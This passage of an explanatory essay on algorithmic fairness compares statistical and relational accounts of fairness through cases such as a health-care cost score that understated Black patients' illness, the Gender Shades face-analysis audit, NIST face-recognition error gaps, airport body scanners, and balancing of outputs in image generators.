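Fish and Stark call these equilibria discriminatory. But in the case that satisfies all the definitions, no group does worse than any other. A defender of demographic parity can reasonably say that the measure showed no gap between groups because there was none. Hedden and many other defenders of statistical criteria discuss what fairness requires of a prediction, and do not claim that meeting the criterion is all a firm owes its workers. The example is a good answer to a company that advertises its equal selection rates as proof that it treats applicants well, but it does not show that the rates fail to detect discrimination against women.

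American law already distinguishes, to some extent, between fairness to a group and fairness to its members. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test for promotions that 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed. The agency then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates (23 percent) than of the white candidates (13.5 percent). The Supreme Court still allowed Black employees who had failed the test to challenge it, because Title VII protects individuals and good results for the group did not excuse an unjustified barrier for those who failed.

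The game can also model a wrong done to a group. Suppose a firm believes that women could earn 0.5 elsewhere and men 1.5, and the candidates believe it too. The firm hires everyone but pays the women a third as much as the men. With cases like this in mind, Fish and Stark suggest that racial discrimination may often take the form of beliefs about outside options. An auditor who used only a four-fifths test would miss the pay gap, because the firm hires both groups at the same rate and the ratio is 1.00. Demographic parity applied to the wage offers would detect it.

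A gap between firms is harder to find. In the next example, each firm pays all its workers the same wage.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 90 | 10 |
| Men | 10 | 90 |
| Wage for everyone | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Neither firm's offers differ by sex, but across the two firms women earn an average of 0.6 and men 1.4, so the average payoff is -0.4 for women and 0.4 for men. Fish and Stark mention people who work in fast food, package delivery and unpaid care at home as workers who employers believe have poor alternatives. If the harm fell mainly on one group concentrated in such jobs, an audit of one employer's software would miss it. A survey of the whole market would find it, and the result would still be a statistical difference between groups.

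The selection-rate rule misses the group harms in these examples because auditors look at too few outcomes or too few employers. Better statistics could reveal both kinds of harm. But no comparison between groups will show what is wrong with paying everyone a wage of 0. Objecting to that requires a standard for how a firm may treat anyone.

It is less clear whether Fish and Stark's definition supplies a distinctively relational standard. It depends on a payoff threshold, so a wage of 1 is blatantly unfair but a wage of 1.01 is not. If the firm paid more than 2, it would lose money, and the equilibrium would be blatantly unfair to the firm. Fish and Stark set this case aside because a firm may not count as a moral agent, but their formula does not identify who has power over whom. They also accept that a rule maximising the smallest payoff would give their preferred result in this game, though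 they expect the relational approach to differ more from that rule where people disagree about what they need from each other.

A market-wide minimum wage of 1.01 would remove the blatant unfairness to workers. The firm could still keep nearly all the gains, and the candidate could still accept whatever it offered because she thought she had nowhere else to go. Anderson would see that dependence as part of the injustice, but Fish and Stark's definition would no longer count it.

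## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of need

The model in the hiring example copied managers' mistakes because its target variable, the quantity it learned to predict, was their past decisions. The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score that health systems used to find patients with complex medical needs. The manufacturer had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost.

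### Who got extra care

Health systems used the score to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so they should go to the patients who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to predict, health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. By industry estimates, they apply similar tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

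The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all of them insured. They compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3 percent more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. Earlier medical research suggests that the gap in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a 30 percent difference in mortality.

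To see how many places this affected, the researchers simulated a correction by comparing the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it. They swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A hospital could not simply adopt this procedure, because it sorts patients by race and relies on illnesses that the hospital would have to predict.

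The four-fifths rule used in hiring, which compares selection rates, would have wrongly identified white patients as the disadvantaged group. Black patients accounted for about 12 percent of the yearly records but 17.7 percent of those above the cut-off, so the score selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. Their greater need would have justified an even higher selection rate.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

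The score was well calibrated for cost. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 in the following year and white patients $34,059. At the median score the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. Let R be the score, C the patient's cost and H the number of chronic illnesses. On average,

E(C | R, Black) ≈ E(C | R, white)

E(H | R, Black) > E(H | R, white)

Both statements are true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, a Black patient's care cost $1,801 less per year than a white patient's. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

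Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending on a white patient and $1,500 on a Black patient, and a model predicts everybody's costs perfectly. If the programme admits patients with predicted costs of at least $6,000, a white patient must have three illnesses to qualify and a Black patient must have four. Improving the model's accuracy cannot close this gap, since it already predicts costs perfectly.

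So a model can be calibrated for its target variable and still be unfair with respect to what the target stands for. The problem differs slightly from the one with arrests in Broward County, where the records missed many crimes. Here the insurance claims recorded spending well enough, but it was a mistake to treat spending as a record of illness.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then used the same patients to train three models of their own, which differed only in their targets. Like the manufacturer, they left out race. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

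| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share. The model became worse at finding expensive patients, but it found almost as much of the avoidable cost. This weakens the best defence of predicting total cost, that the programmes exist partly to save money. The programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care, so even a health system trying only to save money would have had reason to predict avoidable costs instead.

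The manufacturer's choice was nonetheless ordinary. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of scores. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted illnesses from each band, the share would have been 26.9 percent.

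The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. This greatly improved who gets a high score, but it does not show how much healthier the newly selected patients would become.

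### Need and fairness as measurements

Nobody can observe a patient's need directly, so people have to infer it from things they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the social-science term "construct" for an abstraction like this, and "operationalization" for the way people infer it. The health-care score operationalized need as future cost. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many unfair systems result from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization, which developers overlook when they treat the measurement as the construct itself.

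Social scientists test a proxy for reliability and validity. A reliable measure gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. One measure of teacher effectiveness was so unreliable that it gave a New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A reliable measure can still be wrong, so Jacobs and Wallach set out seven aspects of validity. The right-hand column applies them to the health-care score, partly following their discussion.

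| Aspect of validity | What an evaluator checks | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, sicker patients usually cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, cost also depends on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with accepted measures of the same construct? | Broadly, since cost and illness are highly correlated |
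| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct? | Yes, it picks up unequal access, which varies with race |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the measure leaves out? | Poorly, since Black patients were sicker at equal scores |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded theories about the construct? | It would understate racial differences in health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Healthier white patients get places ahead of sicker Black patients |

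A developer who checked only the first and third rows could have approved the score in good faith. Validity is a matter of degree, and some evidence about it is much stronger. On discriminant validity, Jacobs and Wallach cite the finding that only 18 percent of the selected patients were Black. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because Black patients were an even smaller share of the sample. Comparing how ill patients of different races were at the same score shows the harm.

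Fairness is a construct too, but people disagree about what it means as well as how to measure it. An equal false positive rate is one measure, and Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide to a software package for measuring fairness, describes demographic parity as another. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the COMPAS dispute was about values, and that arguing it in mathematical terms hid the choice of values from the people it affected most.

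Their tests can reveal a poor measure of an agreed construct, but they are less useful for choosing between rival ideas of fairness. Consequential validity helps most with that choice because it requires evaluators to ask what kind of world they want to live in, but people who disagree about fairness will often disagree about that too.

### Later tests of the proxies

A count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy, because patients generally have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on measured blood values. Each model selected 10 percent of all participants for testing. The models trained on recorded diagnoses selected 32 percent of non-white participants with unrecorded diabetes, while those trained on blood values selected 89 percent. For white participants with unrecorded diabetes, the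 share selected was the same with both kinds of model.

Most of this gain came from testing many more non-white people. The measured-value model selected 74 percent of the non-white participants who had no recorded diagnosis, up from 26 percent. Selecting 74 percent of them at random would have included about 74 percent of the cases. With either model, only about 3 percent of those selected had diabetes. The extra tests still seem reasonable, since unrecorded diabetes was almost four times as common among non-white participants. But the new target improved how tests were divided between groups much more than how individuals were chosen within them.

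*Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms*, also from 2026, examines how states identify medically frail adults on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Existing algorithms miss most adults with functional disabilities, and the problem is worse for Black, American Indian and Alaska Native, and rural enrollees. The proposed redesign counts more diagnoses and drops the requirement for a doctor's certification. It narrows the racial gaps, although rural and urban members of the same racial group still fare differently. Because it changes what people must do before the state recognises their need, the redesign reforms the institution as well as the data.

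Other researchers have looked for ways to identify a poor prediction target early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, re-examined the choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased target.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a formal test. An evaluator names one or more acceptable outcomes, Y₁ to Yₘ, and an impermissible one, Z, such as race. The loss L measures how far the model's predictions, after calibration to each outcome, are from what happened. The model passes if there is good statistical evidence that

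E(L for Z) > E(L for Yⱼ), for every acceptable outcome Yⱼ

To pass, a model must predict every acceptable outcome better than the impermissible one. In an example from university admissions, a model passed when the impermissible outcome was gender but not when it was race. A failure is inconclusive, but Coston thinks developers should respond by asking whether they chose the right prediction problem.

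The health-care score would probably pass if the acceptable outcome were high cost and the impermissible one were race, but would probably fail if the acceptable outcome were serious illness and the impermissible one were high cost. The evaluator therefore has to suspect that cost is the wrong target before using the test to confirm it.

Even a perfect measure of need would only be a proxy for benefit, since some very sick patients may gain little from extra care. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 9,266 adults on Medicaid in Washington State that was designed to test whether choosing people by predicted benefit reduces acute care more than choosing them by predicted risk.

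### Whether the repair required a relational judgment

Defenders of statistical definitions can claim much of the credit for this case. Obermeyer and colleagues found the harm by comparing group averages at equal scores, which is a calibration test with illness instead of cost as the outcome. The manufacturer could repeat the test after the repair, and the size of the remaining gap showed how well the repair had worked. Hedden could say that the score had always violated his criterion when judged against the right outcome.

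In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) also regard the episode as a preventable error in choosing what to predict. Like Corbett-Davies and Goel on bail, they warn against equalising selection or error rates. In their lung cancer example, 74 percent of Black people and 62 percent of white people are recommended for scans, and lowering the Black share to match the white share would deny scans to people who could expect to benefit from them.

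A relational egalitarian can correctly reply that the statistics were reassuring until someone decided that illness mattered more than cost. But that decision did not require a theory of social hierarchy. The programmes' stated purpose was to help patients with complex needs, and the researchers judged the score by that purpose. A luck egalitarian, or someone who only wanted to improve health as much as possible, would have done the same.

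The relational argument is stronger if the purpose of the score is in dispute. Suppose an insurer said it wanted to manage spending and had never meant to measure need. Cost would then be the right target, and the score would be calibrated for it. A critic would have to argue that an insurer may not ration help according to how much the health system has previously been willing to spend on people like the patient. The critic would be objecting to giving a group's interests less weight, which Anderson calls a hierarchy of standing.

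Obermeyer and colleagues list transport, work, child care, discrimination and distrust of doctors as possible reasons for the spending gap. In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Ruha Benjamin objects that such language obscures who is responsible. She writes that Black patients do not "cost less" so much as they are "valued less", and that the problem is untrustworthy medical institutions rather than patients' lack of trust.

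The spending data alone cannot establish this, because a patient who cannot get time off work may also have lower costs. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those with Black doctors accepted significantly more preventive care, which is good evidence that relations between doctors and patients are part of the explanation. This also affects what counts as a repair, because a new target can give sicker Black patients more places in the programme while the health system continues to spend $1,801 less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Benjamin wants tools that assess how institutions produce risk, so that the public can hold those institutions accountable.

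Some targets would remain contentious even if the records were perfect. Coots and colleagues describe a lung cancer model that predicts how many years of life a scan would add. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and where people live, so the same early diagnosis may add fewer years for them. Even if the prediction is correct, a health system still has to decide whether a shorter expected life should count against a patient.

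## Face analysis, body scanners and exclusion

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and white patients because the hospital's records already included patients' race. Auditors of software that analyses faces or bodies often have no such records, so they must decide how to group people before computing any rates. Their choice of groups determines which harms the rates can show.

### The Gender Shades audit

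In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered software that labelled a photographed face male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the three products in *Gender Shades*. Existing collections of test photos showed mostly light-skinned people (80 percent in one and 86 percent in another), so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose the parliaments of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women hold many of the seats.

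Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and people in one category can have very different skin. A dermatologist made the final decision on each face's type using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. They called the first three types lighter and the last three darker. The table gives the share of each group that the software mislabelled.

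| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(Buolamwini and Gebru describe these figures as one minus the predictive value, but they add up to the overall rates only if they are shares of each group.)

IBM's software mislabelled 35 percent of darker women, compared with 20 percent of women overall and 22 percent of darker faces overall, so comparing faces only by gender or only by skin type would have understated the problem. Poor photographs do not fully explain the gap, because the South African portraits were of consistent quality and included many people of both skin types, yet all of Microsoft's mistakes on them involved darker women. Skin colour may not be the whole cause either, since the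 training photos may have lacked certain facial shapes or ways of presenting as a woman.

These results describe 2017 software for face analysis, which labels a face. Face recognition, which police and airports use to identify people, is a different task.

### Current face recognition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition algorithms that developers send it. A false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photos of two different people. In 2019 NIST reported that most algorithms had different error rates for different groups.

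NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, describes the leading face recognition algorithms as very accurate but still uneven across demographic groups. The gaps in false positives are much larger than those in false negatives. False positives are more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, although some algorithms treat groups nearly alike.

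False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. One algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of photos of different Polish men aged 20 to 35, but 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. In a separate test of database searches, NIST estimated that one algorithm confused West African women with each other about 60 times as often as East European women, while another did so about 4 times as often. Better photography would not remove these gaps. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, bad lighting mainly causes missed matches, whereas false matches also occur with excellent photos, for instance when the training data contained too few people from a group.

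A false match harms different people depending on how the system is used. At a boarding gate, a false match may let a stowaway onto the plane, which harms the airline. When a stadium scans a crowd for people on a watchlist, almost nobody in the crowd is on the list, so the errors fall on bystanders. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for a match high enough to protect the group with the most false positives. That single threshold then applies to everyone, which leads to more missed matches.

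### Equal accuracy and unequal surveillance

Suppose developers closed these gaps completely. NIST's own method for predicting false alarms shows why the burden could remain unequal. If false matches between groups are rare, the number of false alarms in a group is roughly

people searched × false match rate × photos of that group in the database

Many search algorithms follow this rule, but not all. In the hypothetical city below, the software is equally accurate for both groups, and nobody it scans is in the police database.

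| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Photos in the police database | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| People scanned | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| False match rate for each pair of photos | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance of a false alarm per scan | 4% | 1% |
| False alarms | 400 | 25 |

In this example, group a gets 16 times as many false alarms because police photograph and scan more of its members. The example has some basis in fact. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 American police departments that found officers were more likely to stop Black people and run face searches on them.

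A defender of statistical definitions can address this by counting false alarms per resident instead of errors per pair of photos. But some critics would object even if the software never made a mistake, because police could then identify any member of group a at a protest or a clinic, and residents would have no way to make the police explain why. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) quotes J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who urges researchers to do more than contest how algorithms define protected groups, and to join heavily policed communities in rejecting the idea that human beings belong in cages. On this view, more accurate software can increase what Anderson calls domination.

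Defenders of face recognition can reply that accuracy protects innocent people. Grother's (2026) talk on the state of the technology, *Face Recognition*, included the cases of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, both of whom police arrested after false matches. Defenders can also argue that unequal surveillance is the fault of the police and would be just as wrong if officers did it by eye, but the software can search for far more faces than an officer could. Grother puts the number of faces a person can remember at around 5,000, while a computer can search a database of any size. A city that buys an accurate system therefore gives its police a new power, and knowing that error rates are equal is not enough to decide whether they should have it over people who cannot hold them to account.

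### The body scanner

Kong discusses a case from the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock, who wrote in 2018 about airport body scanners whose own categories cause the problem. The developers had trained the scanners on images labelled female or male, and a security officer had to choose one of the two for each traveller. The scanner then looked for departures from the statistical norm for that sex. A nonbinary traveller's body may fit neither norm, so the scanner often raised an alarm whichever option the officer chose, and the traveller faced an extra check.

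An audit that compared women with men could miss this. Suppose 10,000 travellers pass through a scanner and none carries anything forbidden. Of these, 100 have bodies that fit neither norm, and officers choose "female" for half of them and "male" for the other half. The scanner wrongly flags 80 percent of these 100 travellers and 4 percent of the rest.

| | Scanned as female | Scanned as male |
|---|---|---|
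| Travellers | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged, among the 4,950 who fit the norm | 198 | 198 |
| Flagged, among the 50 who do not | 40 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The scanner satisfies error-rate parity between the recorded sexes, but it is 20 times as likely to flag a harmless traveller whose body fits neither sex's norm as one whose body fits either.

To measure the gap, an auditor would need a record of who these travellers are, which official data seldom contain. NIST's tests of face searches use two sexes. About 0.2 percent of the people in its database have photos with conflicting entries for sex, which NIST says could reflect a change in what the person reported or a typing error. Adding a third gender option to the form would help, but travellers would then have to disclose their gender to a security agency. It would also record the wrong thing, because the scanner reacts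 to body shape and some nonbinary people would pass without an alarm.

Hanna and colleagues similarly argue that the race a person claims, the race strangers assume and the person's skin colour are different variables, and that a researcher should choose the one through which the harm occurs. For example, strangers' assumptions matter most for racial profiling, while a person's own identity matters more for voting.

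An auditor could also find the excluded travellers by linking each person's trips, without asking about gender. If everyone had a 4.8 percent chance of a false alarm and the alarms were independent, only about 1 traveller in 4 million would set off the scanner on five trips in a row. In the example, about 33 of the 100 travellers who do not fit would. Comparing rates can therefore reveal a group that the categories leave out, if somebody looks for it and has the right data. But the linked records would also give the agency a list of people with unusual bodies.

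The case suggests a separate definition of unfairness as exclusion, under which a system is unfair if it judges people by categories that do not include them. Being left out of a system altogether is different and can be an advantage. Someone whom face recognition fails to identify may have trouble entering an office, but may also escape a police search. The nonbinary traveller has no such advantage, because the scanner still inspects the traveller's body despite having no category for it.

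### Kong's four representational harms

Kong uses the scanner as an example of "reifying", one of four representational harms in her argument for combining distributive and relational equality. She agrees with Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan that unfair machine learning is wrong because it sustains structural inequality, the lasting disadvantages that institutions and everyday norms impose on some groups. They base fairness on equality of opportunity, which Kong thinks explains what is wrong with withholding jobs or loans from a group, but not what is wrong with the harms below.

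| Harm | What the system does | Example | Hierarchy it reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Ties a group to a social role | Translation software turns a gender-neutral Turkish sentence into "He is a doctor" | Esteem |
| Demeaning | Depicts a group as lower in status | Photo software labels Black people as gorillas | Esteem |
| Erasing | Leaves a group out or fails to recognise it | Face software works poorly for Black women | Standing |
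| Reifying | Treats a social identity as fixed by nature | Body scanners allow only "female" and "male" | Standing |

Kong argues that even an accurate stereotype can do harm. Even if most doctors are men, software that always makes the doctor a man strengthens the expectation that prestigious jobs belong to men. Demeaning images harm esteem more directly by presenting a group as deserving contempt. Erasing and reifying affect standing because institutions that rely on such software give little weight to the interests of the people it fails. Kong treats domination, the remaining hierarchy in Anderson's scheme, as part of the wider structural inequality rather than matching it to any one harm. Under that inequality, people cannot contest the systems used to judge them.

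The harms often overlap. In 2017 researchers found that image classifiers often mistook the traditional wedding clothes of South Asian bridegrooms for chain mail. The error presented Western weddings as normal and South Asian ones as strange. Kong explains this with Young's idea of "cultural imperialism", in which a dominant group's outlook makes other people both invisible and conspicuous.

Kong's example of erasing no longer fits the evidence well. The products in the Gender Shades audit did process Black women's faces, but often classified them as men. In current recognition tests, the larger problem is that algorithms match African and Asian women too readily, and a woman wrongly matched to a watchlist is, if anything, too visible. Kong could still call this a harm to standing, because developers and operators accept a level of error for these women that they would probably not accept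 for European men.

### Could respect be distributed?

The "gorilla" label does not deprive the person in the photo of money or opportunity. Kong says it is wrong because it ranks Black people below others, a wrong that a theory about the distribution of goods does not explain.

A distributive egalitarian might answer that every group should bear an equal burden of demeaning portrayals. Kong gives Young's reply that respect arises from relations between people and cannot be divided the way goods can. She also argues that the reason for giving everyone an equal share of respect must be that all people are moral equals, which is already the relational principle.

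The appeal to moral equality is not enough to establish a relation, because a luck egalitarian may also start from moral equality and conclude that people should have equal shares of income, and income is not a relation. Kong's point about dividing respect is more persuasive. Suppose photo software gives the "gorilla" label to 1 in 10,000 Black people and to no white people. A developer could equalise the burden by making the software give white people the label just as often. This would insult more people without helping anyone, and the insults would not be equal, because racists have long used this comparison to deny that Black people are human.

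An analyst could give the label a larger negative weight when the person is Black, but would need a relational account to explain why the weight should be larger. The same is true of the penalty for bail decisions that defendants cannot appeal.

### Why Kong keeps both kinds of equality

Kong attributes to Zhang the view that relational equality is enough, but she does not reach that conclusion herself. She describes a lawsuit in which LGBTQ video makers alleged that YouTube's algorithms flagged harmless videos as adult content when they contained words such as "gay" or "transgender". The creators said they lost advertising income, which is an allocative harm. If they were right, the software also marked ordinary gay and transgender life as indecent. Neither compensation nor an apology alone would repair both the financial loss and the stigma.

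Kong borrows from the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argues that racism and sexism each involve both unfair distribution and a lack of recognition, and that fixing one doesn't automatically fix the other. Kong worries that a theory with only one principle will treat the other kind of harm as a side effect and neglect it. Feminist and anti-racist critics made the same complaint about Marxists who expected racism and sexism to disappear along with class exploitation.

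This is a good practical reason to check for both harms, but a weaker reason to think there are two basic principles. Under Anderson's theory, unequal shares are already wrong when they come from a hierarchy or support one. A separate distributive principle would be most useful where there is no hierarchy, as with the borrower rejected because her name was Jamila. Kong sets such cases aside by limiting her subject to structural inequality. If an insurer wrongly charges the owners of red cars more, she considers the problem mainly economic and of little help in explaining why unfairness is wrong. A purely relational theorist can explain most of the cases that remain.

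### Relational ethics and the critical race critique

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, uses "relational" more broadly. In *Algorithmic injustice* (2021), she draws on sources including the southern African philosophy of ubuntu and Black feminist thought to argue that people become who they are through their relations with others. Data that leaves out those relations can therefore mislead. She asks researchers to begin with the people a system harms most, and to try to understand why a pattern exists before predicting from it. She also expects judgments about fairness to need continual revision because social norms change.

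An auditor who followed Birhane's approach would talk to travellers whom the scanner repeatedly flags before choosing any groups to compare. The problem came to light through this kind of experience, which Costanza-Chock wrote about first-hand. The auditor would also seriously consider whether the airport should use the scanner at all. But Birhane offers critical reflection rather than a procedure, and an airport choosing between two scanners would still need a way to compare them.

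Hanna and colleagues also want to start from the viewpoint of oppressed groups, and they add an objection to the statistical definitions themselves. Parity criteria treat groups as interchangeable. If an auditor measures unfairness as

| P(error given group a) - P(error given group b) |

then swapping the two groups leaves the result unchanged. An error rate of 35 percent for Black women and 0 percent for white men counts the same as the reverse, although only one of these would add to a long history of exclusion. Hanna and colleagues think the formula treats race as an attribute of individuals, like height, when it is a relation that laws and institutions created.

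How and when race is recorded also affects the rates. ProPublica's COMPAS data sorted defendants into six racial categories, but one of the reporters told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how Broward County had assigned those categories. Sociologists have found that people who lose a job or go to prison may later identify with a darker racial group. If jail can change a person's recorded race, a comparison of jail outcomes by race is partly circular.

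A defender of parity can say that the symmetry is deliberate, because a rule that ignores which group is worse off will protect any group, including one whose disadvantage nobody has yet recognised. Hanna and colleagues criticise parity as a goal, but their criticism applies much less to the use of rates to describe what is happening. They praise audits such as *Gender Shades* that report error rates for each group. They also reject a proposal to replace race with "race-like" categories that software would infer from patterns of segregation, because people and institutions still act on race itself.

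Rashida Richardson and colleagues studied 13 American jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems used data that police had produced while under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. That was reason enough to distrust the predictions, even without comparing them by race.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

People who experience a harm often know things that an auditor does not, but they may disagree with each other. Some residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood may want face recognition to catch violent offenders, while others want to ban it. Kong accepts that no individual or subgroup can speak for a whole community, but neither she nor Birhane provides a rule for settling such disagreements. Kong also warns of "participation washing", in which a company consults people only to look inclusive. Members of a majority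 group can feel demeaned too, so a relational egalitarian needs evidence of an actual hierarchy as well as testimony.

Kong also holds that any one of the four harms is enough to show that a model causes representational harm. She models this on Young's account, in which a group is oppressed if it suffers any one of five forms of oppression. It is less clear whether a single output can be enough, though one "gorilla" label can be, because the insult draws on an existing hierarchy. Inspecting the scanner's two options is enough to establish reification, without counting alarms.

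Kong's framework depends on statistics for two of its four harms, stereotyping and erasing. Software stereotypes when it nearly always translates a doctor's neutral pronoun as "he", and it erases when it fails to recognize one group's faces much more often than others'. A critic has to count outputs and compare rates to prove either, because a single "he" is a reasonable guess and every face recognition system sometimes fails.

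### When inclusion injures

The usual remedy for exclusion is to collect more data about the people left out, and Kong recommends more diverse datasets as a first step. Her best example is Masakhane, a project in which more than 400 people from at least 20 countries built translation data for African languages that software developers had neglected. The participants shaped the project's decisions, and their work could help someone with a CV in Igbo apply for a job in Germany.

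With face recognition, the same remedy could mean photographing more Black women so that police can identify them more reliably. The women would face fewer false matches, but also more effective surveillance, which they may never have wanted. Hanna and colleagues see another danger in IBM's *Diversity in Faces* dataset, which labelled the dimensions and proportions of people's faces. They fear such measurements could revive attempts to read character from facial features, which scientists once used to support racism.

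A third gender option on the body scanner might reduce false alarms, but it could harm people in a similar way, because an officer would still have to guess each traveller's gender or make the traveller announce it in a queue. A scanner that compared every body with the same model would not need to know the traveller's gender, although an auditor would still have to check whose bodies set it off.

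## Stereotypes in generated text and images

An auditor can check an airport scanner's alarms against whether each traveller was carrying something forbidden. But an image generator asked for "a doctor" produces a picture of a person who does not exist. It does not choose among candidates, and no fact determines what the doctor should look like.

Most statistical definitions of fairness, including those based on error rates and predictive parity, depend on whether a predicted outcome occurred, and generated text and images have no such outcome to check. The definitions also need a population. A court knows which defendants it scored, but an auditor could compare the doctors a generator depicts with the doctors of one country, all the world's doctors or everyone alive.

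*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers broadly agree that fairness depends on context, but developers release general-purpose models for uses they cannot foresee. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) describes three ways in which such a model can represent social groups. It can infer which groups a user belongs to and adjust its answers. It can describe a group, for instance when someone asks about another country's religious holiday. It can also impersonate a member of a group, as a tutor or companion. A credit model, by contrast, represents an applicant only as more or less likely to repay.

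### Balancing the outputs

Developers commonly respond by changing the mix of people in the outputs, and Kong describes several ways to do this. Bansal and colleagues added phrases such as "irrespective of their gender" to the prompt. Lu and colleagues added a copy of each training sentence with the pronoun swapped. Maudslay and colleagues instead swapped gendered words in the existing sentences with a probability of one half. If 80 of 100 training sentences about doctors use "he" and 20 use "she", adding copies produces 100 of each, while swapping words in place leaves about 50 of each. A developer can also fine-tune a finished model, training it further on selected examples until its pictures show the desired mix.

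All of these methods apply demographic parity to depictions. For the prompt "a doctor", the requirement is

P(woman | "a doctor") = P(man | "a doctor")

In hiring, demographic parity compares the rates at which an employer selects men and women from a pool of applicants. Generated images show imaginary people, so there is no such pool, and a developer who wants proportional rather than equal shares has to choose one. Suppose women are 40 percent of a country's doctors and 55 percent of its medical students. A generator that produced 100 pictures of doctors would satisfy some version of parity if it showed 40 women (matching doctors), 50 (equal shares) or 55 (matching medical students).

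Kong objects that developers who balance outputs treat a relation between groups as a quantity to distribute. This objection is persuasive for insults, which are still unacceptable when every group receives the same number. But stereotyping is partly a matter of quantity, because one picture of a male doctor is harmless, while a set in which nearly every doctor is a man is not. Balancing is therefore a sensible fix when a request does not specify the person's sex or race.

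### Where balancing fails

In February 2024 Google temporarily stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people. Gemini had depicted a pope as a Black woman, a Nazi soldier as Asian and a Founding Father of the United States as Indigenous. According to Kong, Google had increased the diversity of Gemini's outputs in response to earlier criticism, but without grounding them in history.

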